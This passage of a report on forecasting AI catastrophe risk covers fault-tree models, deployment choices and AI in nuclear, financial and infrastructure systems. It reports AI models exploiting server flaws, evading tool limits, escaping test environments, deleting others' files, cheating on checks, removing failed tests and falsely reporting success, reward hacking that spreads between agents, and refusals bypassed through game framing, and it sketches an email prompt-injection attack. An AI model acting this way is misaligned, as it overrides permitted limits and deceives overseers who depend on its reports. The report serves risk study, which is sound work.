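This is harder for experts than it looks. Righetti calculates that a procedure with 14 hard steps and a 3% error rate at each step, taken from surgery, would succeed 65% of the time if the steps were independent. But a surgeon who has just completed ten operations without a mistake is probably a good surgeon, and so is more likely than average to complete the eleventh. Righetti similarly uses judgement to adjust O upwards, because anyone who could do the laboratory work is probably unusually capable.

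In SaferAI's cyber models, experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming only that the previous step succeeded. This is enough if nobody can reach that step without passing all the earlier ones, but the expert has to remember that those earlier steps succeeded too. In the example of the skilled and unskilled intruders, a third step of the same difficulty has a 37% chance of success after one known success and 48% after two.

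Nobody can model every dependency between factors, because each pair might need its own estimate, and five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Murray and colleagues, for instance, leave out the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more people would presumably attack if attacks succeeded more often.

### Missing routes and poor measurements

A model covers only the routes that someone has thought of. Engineers can allow for other routes by adding a "leak" to an OR gate. The leak is the chance that the event happens in a way the model doesn't include. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their method simple. If an attacker has two known ways in, each with a 10% chance of working, the total chance of getting in is 19%. A leak of 10% would raise it to 27%.

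Jackson and colleagues base much of their paper on a workshop with 22 experts, where participants gave missing routes to harm as a reason to treat many current risk models as lower bounds. SaferAI's cyber models aren't clearly lower bounds. They leave out some kinds of attack, but they assume that attackers can use all of the AI's abilities and that defenders add no new measures in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates.

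AI also fits badly into a fault tree. Engineers can divide a power network into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a modern AI model can't usefully be divided this way, and that it may fail in ways its designers never considered. They propose working through a checklist of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its affordances (the means people have given it to act on the world, such as internet access) and the areas of life it could affect. The assessor traces routes forward from these features to harms, and back from harms to the features.

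The assessor chooses a broad band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, instead of an exact probability. The checklist makes it harder to overlook a whole category of danger, though Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Bands reflect thin evidence better than exact figures do, but the range widens quickly when they are multiplied along a chain. Three factors that each lie between 10% and 100% could multiply to anything from 0.1% to 100%.

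The link between benchmarks and real attacks is probably the weakest part of SaferAI's cyber models. Neither benchmark covers social engineering (tricking people into granting access or sending money), which phishing depends on. Yet amateur phishing had the largest increase at the 2025 level. That result seems to rest on a general assumption in the language model's estimates that AI can write convincing personal emails, which is reasonable but has little to do with the benchmark scores.

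Adding more detail doesn't solve these problems, because replacing one guess with ten smaller guesses adds no new evidence. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify more complex models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

SaferAI's models estimate average yearly losses, which don't show how likely a single $100 billion event is. A loss of $1 billion every year and a loss of $100 billion once a century have the same yearly average, but only the second involves a $100 billion catastrophe. The models' damage curves also have a fixed maximum, while real cyber losses have a heavy tail. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that extreme losses probably need separate modelling.

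### Testing a model before the event

Analysts can't check a risk model against outcomes because there are almost no catastrophes on record. They can't even confirm Righetti's estimate of the risk without AI. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly chance of such an epidemic is below 0.15% would take about 2,000 years without one.

Righetti's figure is close to that of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, which gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a large epidemic in 2028. Righetti used the same panel's answers to estimate some of the factors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

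Analysts can still check parts of a model. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one input and see how much the result changes. Righetti gives L for the least educated group as about 0.1% in the summary and 0.05% in the body of the report, but using the lower figure reduces the total risk without AI by only about 4%. Halving L for biology PhDs reduces it by about 35%, so better evidence on that figure would be far more useful. Workshop participants also suggested checking whether the same factors rank as most important when different people supply the estimates. A model that fails these checks is hard to defend, though one that passes can still be wrong.

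Predictions about smaller events would be a better test. Murray and colleagues want to predict the results of trials that compare people working with and without AI, and to publish those predictions before the results are known. One of their ransomware models also predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. Security companies should be able to detect an increase of that size.

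It would be harder to show that AI had caused the increase, because AI models and criminal tactics are changing at the same time. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, analysts will also have less recent data on attacks without AI for comparison, and may need trials to estimate AI's effect.

### When the total is wrong

A model can support a good decision even if its estimate of total damage is far off. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement about which measures work best may matter more than agreement about the amount of damage. Suppose one model puts a company's yearly losses from cyberattacks at $2 million and another at $20 million. If both show that installing software updates faster prevents more damage than training staff, the company knows which to do first. For this reason, the workshop favoured using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters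 do. Where the models disagree, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

The arithmetic supports this argument for a single chain. If the total is a product, halving one factor halves the total, whether the true figure is 0.015% or 1.5%. The argument is weaker when there are several routes. With two known routes at 10% each, closing one cuts the risk from 19% to 10%, almost half. If the model omits a third route with the same chance, the true reduction is from 27% to 19%, a relative cut of only 30%. Attackers may also switch to the remaining routes. Models that all omit the same route can also produce the same wrong ranking.

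The total still matters when comparing the risk with a fixed limit or with the benefits of an AI system, but many decisions about safeguards depend on proportions. Murray and colleagues suggest extending their models to include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI. If safeguards denied the AI's help to 70% of the attackers in Righetti's model, the yearly risk would be 0.3 × 1.05% + 0.7 × 0.15%, or 0.42%, instead of 1.05%. Even if all three figures were wrong by a factor of ten, the safeguards would still remove 70% of the risk that AI adds, provided that the attackers denied help are as dangerous as those who get it.

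## How deployment changes the risk

The probabilities in a risk model apply only to a particular deployment. In the blackout example, the manual backup failed one time in ten. If the operator put the same AI model in charge of the backup, the chance of the backup failing could rise to near certainty without any change in the AI model's capabilities, because whatever brought down the main system would probably bring down the backup too.

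Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, base a method for assessing the risk of loss of control on choices like this. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would make loss of control possible or how strong those capabilities would have to be. They disagree, for example, about whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Someone who is about to connect an AI system to a mailbox or a power station can't wait for researchers to agree, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on what the operator can decide now.

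### Three factors and the questions they raise

The deployment context is the combination of a use and a setting. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the army select targets are both in a military setting, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. A malfunction there would do more damage, and complexity and lack of time make it more likely to spread before anyone can stop it, though the malfunction itself isn't necessarily more likely to occur.

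A system's affordances are its means of acting, such as an internet connection or the ability to open cloud computing accounts. Its permissions are what it may do with them without asking. For example, a system might be able to reach a social media site and read posts there but not have permission to publish any. Permission to publish would be useless to a system that couldn't reach the site.

Stix and colleagues apply the framework to an AI system that manages someone's email. Their checklist reduces to a few questions:

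| Factor | Questions for the assessor | Answers for the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What is the worst that a failure could do? Which other systems would it affect? | Little, if the inbox holds newsletters and invitations. A great deal, if a leak could endanger someone's life. |
| Affordances | Does the task need this access? What else could the system do with it? | Replying to email doesn't need internet access. Access to all the user's files could leak any of them, so one folder is safer. |
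| Permissions | What may the system do without asking? Could the user undo it? | It may archive messages but not delete them. The user approves each reply before it goes out. |

Security engineers call the underlying rule "least privilege", meaning that a system gets only the access its task requires. Stix and colleagues would also let the system see when the user is busy, but not the details of each appointment, and perhaps let it read only the current email thread. They concede that these limits make the system less useful.

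Their example leaves out attackers, which is a serious omission for a system that reads messages from strangers. An attacker could hide instructions in an email telling the system to find a confidential file and send it back. The theft requires the system to read email, open files and send replies, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it. An assessor who approves each ability separately could easily miss the danger of combining them. The answers can also go out of date when a more capable model replaces the old one, even if no settings change, because the new model may use its access in ways the old one didn't.

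The risk also depends on whether software enforces a restriction or the system's instructions only state it. Stix and colleagues mention an AI system that deleted an entire database although its instructions were not to modify the code. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 leading models 23 hacking puzzles under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and in four cases an instruction not to cheat increased cheating. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the computers that ran the test, and blocking web access would have stopped only the searches.

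### Reach of action

People often misjudge how far an AI system's access extends. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what the company's Claude models did on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

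Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Restricting what a model can access works even if nobody yet understands why it misbehaved. However, tests without live websites are less like real use, so they may miss the behaviour that prompted the change.

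In earlier incidents, a misconfiguration connected Claude to the real internet, although its instructions described a simulation with no internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is reasonable, but Claude Mythos 5 still launched attacks after Anthropic's researchers altered a transcript to hint more strongly that the setting was real. Assessors therefore need to test what a system can actually reach, because its operators may be wrong about it.

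Most misbehaviour by AI agents seems to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. About 79% caused either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, while 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and the collection, like the incident databases, can't provide a base rate.

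### Speed relative to human review

Suppose an AI agent approves 600 refunds an hour for a retailer, and an employee can check 30 of them. If 1% of the refunds are wrong, the agent approves six wrong refunds an hour. The employee finds one about every three hours and twenty minutes, by which time about 20 wrong refunds have gone out. A retailer can tolerate that, but the same rates of error and checking would be much more worrying if each action changed a setting in a chemical plant.

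The loss before anyone intervenes is roughly

loss = actions per hour × share that go wrong × damage per error × hours until someone stops the system

Doubling a system's speed doubles the loss from a failure unless people also react faster. The loss can more than double when errors build on one another, as when an agent bases each decision on the results of the last. An operator can cap the number of actions per hour, or hold each action long enough for someone to cancel it. Both measures give up some of the speed that made the system attractive, so there will be pressure to relax them after a few months without an incident.

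Requiring approval for every action looks like a complete solution. At 600 refunds an hour, though, an employee would have six seconds for each.

### Weak human checking

Even with enough time, people who check a machine's work tend to agree with it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. A hospital relying on its most experienced radiologists to catch the system's mistakes would still have missed about half of them.

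A more accurate model can make this problem worse. Suppose a model errs in 1% of cases and an alert reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so errors get through in 0.1% of cases. A better model errs in only 0.2% of cases, but the reviewer sees so few errors that their attention drifts and they catch only 40%. Errors now get through in 0.12% of cases, so the system is slightly less safe even though the model makes one-fifth as many errors. An assessor who assumed the reviewer would still catch 90% would expect 0.02%, a sixth of the true figure.

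*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to model how this could spread through a society. Users keep delegating as long as enough of the answers satisfy them. Each person saves time by checking less, but this makes information less reliable for everyone, so individually sensible choices can leave the whole group worse off. In the model, institutions can prevent this by setting rules, such as a profession requiring its members to check answers. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how common the problem is.

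Reviewers also depend on the AI system's reports of its own work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. In around 2% of them, or roughly 170, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent removed a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. Its private reasoning mentioned the removal, so a reviewer could have found it by reading the full log, but not from the summary alone.

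Using other AI agents as reviewers doesn't fully solve this problem, because an agent can also misreport the review. Some of the agents Zhang studied falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

### Tight links between systems

When one system's output goes straight into another, an error in the first can spread to others. Stix and colleagues advise assessors to trace these connections through ordinary software as well as AI, because an agent that looks harmless may feed a system that can cause harm.

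Bad behaviour can spread between agents, as bad data can. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check), using six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejection was weak protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The cheating also carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

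In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. Whether cheating dies out could therefore depend on how many connections the agents have. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent has a 44% chance of copying cheating that it sees. If each cheating agent's work reaches two new agents, it leads 0.88 more agents to cheat on average, and the spread eventually stops. If it reaches three, the average is 1.32, and the spread accelerates until few agents remain unexposed. An operator could therefore cause contained cheating to become widespread by sharing agents' work more widely, without changing the model.

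The agents in these experiments had automated checks they could cheat, and nobody has shown that dangerous behaviour spreads as easily in a bank or a power company. Still, the experiments make it hard to defend a risk estimate based on testing one agent alone and multiplying the result by the number of agents.

### Sameness of models

Systems can fail together without any connection between them, if they share a flaw. In an invented example, 100 operators each face a 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs $1 billion. The expected loss is 100 × 1% × $1 billion, or $1 billion a year, whether or not they use the same AI model. The pattern of losses is completely different:

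| | Independent failures | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of losing $10 billion or more in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of losing $100 billion in a year | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

If the operators share a flaw, the chance of a year with $100 billion in losses is 1%, or 4.9% over five years, but if their failures are independent, the chance is too small to matter. An analyst who studied each operator separately would find a 1% risk either way and could not tell which case applied.

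Past losses would also be misleading. If all the operators fail together, there is an 82% chance of twenty years without a loss, and the arrangement would look far safer than one in which some operator loses a billion dollars most years.

A shared model can make very large losses more likely even when the operators aren't identical. Suppose only a tenth of each operator's risk comes from a flaw in the shared model, and the rest from local causes. The chance of a $100 billion year is then about 0.1%, a tenth of the earlier figure but still vastly higher than if the operators' failures were independent. In a forecast of very large losses, the shared portion of the risk can matter more than the failure rate.

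Buying from different companies may reduce the shared portion less than it appears to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Mistakes on test questions are not the same as failures in service, so the 60% can't be used directly in the operators' example. It is still a good reason not to enter zero for the shared portion.

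The shared weakness may also lie outside the model. All four incidents in which Claude unexpectedly reached the open internet happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The incidents involved several different models, and comparing the models' designs would not have revealed the common weakness.

### The choice of model

Models differ greatly in how often they misbehave when given the same task and access. Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 as a public record of safety tests. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the cheating test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent,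 asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 tasks like these, the model with the lowest rate would cheat in 8 runs and the model with the highest would cheat in 628. Choosing a model is therefore as much a deployment decision as choosing its permissions. The developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among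 the worst. It also reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's models have the lowest rates in the tracker, so a low cheating rate does not rule out a serious incident.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. The argument is plausible, but the rates of cheating measured in tests may not carry over to real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, made a large difference, while telling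 it that it was being tested made no significant difference. The gap was biggest for models that most often misjudged the purpose of a test, so even the ranking of models could change in real use.

Other measurements may instead be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cases. A forecaster can reasonably use Gray Swan's figures to prefer a model at 0.8% to one at 62.8%. A difference of a few percentage points is a much weaker reason to choose one model over another, and none of the figures is the probability of an accident.

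If every operator picks the model with the best score, each operator becomes safer, but they all end up with the same flaws.

### When deployment lowers the risk

Some deployments make catastrophes less likely. The AI models that found old flaws in major operating systems in 2026 could help attackers, but they also let software companies repair those flaws first. Criminals can still use AI to attack a hospital network that refuses AI-based defences. As with the definition of an AI-driven catastrophe, assessors should compare what happens with the system to what would happen without it. If they list only the ways the system could fail, they will overestimate the risk it adds.

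The two effects can occur together. Suppose the 100 operators now work without AI and fail independently. A new AI system would cut each operator's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%, but all of them would use the same model and fail together. The expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million a year, while the chance of losing $100 billion in a year would rise from almost zero to 0.5%. Every operator would have good reason to adopt the system, but a government might not, because a country can repair one power company with help from the other 99, but not if all of them fail at once.

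If half the operators used a second, independent model, the expected loss would stay at $500 million. The chance of losing $100 billion in a year would fall to 1 in 40,000, but the chance of losing $50 billion would now be about 1%. Using different models can therefore preserve the benefits of AI while making the largest shared failure less likely, but only to the extent that the models' errors differ.

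Delaying deployment out of caution can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study (Kalra and Groves, 2017), modelled two policies for self-driving cars in the United States. One allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long run, waiting never saved lives in the modelled futures, and in some it led to hundreds of thousands more deaths. This was partly because the cars improve with use, so delaying deployment also delayed the improvements.

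This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from a system that replaces fallible people, especially where accidents happen one at a time and people can learn from each one. But cars running the same software could all receive the same faulty update overnight, and no one could predict that from the fleet's average safety record before the update.

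## Deployment in weapons, finance, infrastructure and AI research

Stix and colleagues name critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts for AI. Finance belongs with them, because many businesses would stop working within days if they couldn't make or receive payments. Failures are much easier to undo in some of these fields than in others, since an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade but the military can't recall a ballistic missile after launch.

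### Nuclear warning, advice and launch

Before a nuclear launch, satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, officers judge whether an alarm is real, advisers set out the options, and a leader decides. Militaries could use AI at any of these steps.

Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons is the most alarming possibility and probably the least likely. An article in War on the Rocks sets out an argument for it. The prospect of retaliation doesn't deter a computer unless someone programs it to, so a leader who hands it the decision can make a threat more believable. But that also makes it harder to stop a launch if the computer malfunctions. The Soviet Union partly automated the process in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to let a few duty officers launch if an attack had killed the leadership.

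*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven in total, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that an American defence law for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop. The article argues that AI won't take over the decision to use nuclear weapons because that decision will always be political. This is fairly convincing about launch authority, but a leader who keeps full authority can still act on a false warning.

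Existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and AI could improve how they process and check the information, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. The United States keeps the option of launching before incoming missiles land, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates could leave less than 20 minutes to decide. If AI identified false alarms sooner, a president would have more of that time to think. The center also warns that there are no real data from a nuclear war to train such a system on.

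In September 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles. An AI system trained on simulated attacks might not have classified the alarm as false.

Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms are false even when the warning system is good. If real attacks come once in 1,000 years on average and false alarms once in ten, only about one alarm in 100 is real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, still only about one alarm in eleven would be real. But leaders might trust the improved system much more, and if they became at least ten times as likely to act on each false alarm, the risk of an accidental launch would not fall.

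The most important deployment choice in early warning is probably whether a second source must confirm an alarm without relying on the same AI. The United States has long looked for agreement between infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which track the missile in flight. If one AI model interpreted data from both, a single mistake could produce two matching false warnings.

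Military AI has gone furthest in decision support, where it analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports that several countries already use such systems on the battlefield. Critics at a Washington hearing warned that AI targeting may outpace the people meant to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A mistaken strike could start a wider war if the other side's systems classify it as the start of a larger attack and its leaders feel forced to respond before they understand what happened.

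Battlefield AI can also influence nuclear decisions without anyone intending it to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they receive. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, would require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

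In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes AI integration into nuclear systems as already under way in material listed alongside its *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands*. Both may be right, since "integration" can mean anything from maintenance software to missile warning. Governments keep the details secret, so the current level of exposure is hard to establish.

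A country can also increase the danger without changing its own nuclear systems. If its AI could reliably find another country's submarines and mobile launchers, the other country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to strike first. Shanahan considers this especially destabilising.

Drones are a less likely route to a global catastrophe, which Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions. They concluded that swarms of autonomous weapons were unlikely to kill that many people in the near term, because they were too costly compared with existing weapons of mass destruction. Ukraine has since begun making millions of drones a year, so that cost estimate needs updating. Their conclusion that AI is more dangerous in combination with nuclear weapons still seems sound.

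### Language models in wargames

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

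Models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened all-out nuclear attack in 76%. No model gave in or withdrew. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when a game had no time limit, but won 75% of its games when there was one. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a simulated accident had made its choice more extreme. A test without a deadline would have made the model look much safer than it was.

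Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, found far less use of nuclear weapons. They gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios written by experts, varying the countries and wording. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats, and even the model that recommended using the weapons most often did so in only 1.9% of its answers.

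Part of the gap between the two experiments arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of the games would include it. The rest could come from the scenarios, the models or the way each side's moves provoked the other. Payne's players also had to win a contest, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation.

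The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A staff officer who asked once would not know whether the same model would give different advice if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect a sensible reading of North Korea's position or a stereotype, and the experiment can't show which.

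Refusals are weak protection. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision became a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The game favoured launching, since only one country had nuclear weapons and using them won the game immediately.

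These percentages don't measure the chance that AI will cause a nuclear war, because the models made the choices themselves in invented crises, with nobody to overrule them. Newer models may also behave differently. A forecaster needs to know how often a model's advice changes what human leaders do. To measure that, researchers could give some teams of officials an AI adviser and others the same information without one, and compare their decisions. The existing experiments are more useful for showing what to test before deployment, such as the effects of deadlines, repeated questions and changes of language.

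### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls this "low-hanging fruit", because leaders are unlikely to give that power to a computer anyway. The agreement isn't binding and doesn't cover the use of AI in warning systems or for advice.

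Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first describes an agreement that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Either version would arguably allow a system that gives a person six seconds to approve each strike.

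Two months earlier, the countries had agreed on a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A working channel could help more in a crisis than a general promise, because one side could tell the other that a strike was a mistake. In Payne's games, the models could not distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks.

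A wider treaty is unlikely soon. At the November meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Countries can still act alone, and NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* recommends fail-safe reviews, in which a country searches its own nuclear systems for ways an accidental or unauthorised launch could happen. The United States completed one in 2024.

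Estimates of the probability of AI-driven nuclear war are poor. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the rule of three this only limits the yearly rate to less than about 4%. Forecasters also can't use that record to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) considers the dangers of nuclear weapons comparatively well understood and those of AI uncertain. A forecaster can describe the steps from a false alarm to a launch in some detail, but has to guess how often a leader would believe the alarm, which is the most important number in the estimate.

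### Shared models in finance

Financial firms use AI to detect fraud, assess borrowers, write code and trade. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms said they already used AI. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, though that share may well have grown since. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers named.

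The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, identified this dependence on a few suppliers as a danger to the whole financial system in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also worried that firms using similar models and data would trade in the same way. Suppose 20 funds each hold $50 billion of the same bonds, and every $10 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. If one fund sells a tenth of its bonds because of its model's output, the price falls by 0.25% and hardly anyone notices. If all 20 use that model, they sell $100 billion at once and the price falls by 5%, which may be enough to make other investors sell too.

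Automated trading can turn a fall in share prices into a crash within minutes. On 6 May 2010, before language models could trade, the Dow Jones index dropped about 9% and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. American exchanges now halt all share trading if the market falls 7%, and again at 13% and 20%.

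These barriers work best against a sudden fall in prices. They would help much less if a shared model had approved bad loans for two years, or if a cloud supplier's failure stopped banks from making payments. *Financial Stability in Focus* (Bank of England, 2025) also raises the possibility that an AI trading system could learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely, without being told to.

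Forecasters should count a financial loss as a catastrophe only if it does lasting damage, such as bank failures and job cuts. The dollar amount alone is a poor guide, because American shares are worth well over $50 trillion and a 0.2% fall, which can happen on an ordinary morning, takes more than $100 billion off their value. Financial failures rarely kill people directly, and central banks can lend money to stop a panic, so the worst outcomes are probably less severe than in war.

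In finance, the most important deployment choice is how many firms rely on the same model, and no firm makes that choice alone. Regulators can measure this reliance by collecting data from every firm, and since January 2025 EU law has let them supervise critical technology suppliers directly. But in October 2025, a Financial Stability Board review found that most national monitoring of AI was at an early stage. Because records of past crashes are plentiful, forecasters have better data on how markets fail than on how widely firms now share AI models.

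### Power, water and other infrastructure

Utilities use AI to forecast demand, spot failing equipment and look for intruders. Much of this is advisory, meaning a person or ordinary control software determines how the utility responds to the AI's output. Under direct control, the output changes a valve or switch without anyone approving it, as in the earlier water plant example.

In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical machinery. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems. They want people to remain responsible and equipment to fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. They also favour sending data out to the AI over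 giving it a permanent connection into the control network. This keeps much of AI's value for forecasting and maintenance, while leaving an attacker who takes over the AI no direct way to send commands to the machinery.

Limiting AI to an advisory role doesn't remove the danger. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio electricity company failed without the operators realising. The software didn't control any equipment, but without its warnings the operators failed to react as power lines went out of service. About two hours after the software failed, a blackout spread to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Operators who come to rely on an AI adviser would need a separate way to notice when it had stopped giving advice or was wrong.

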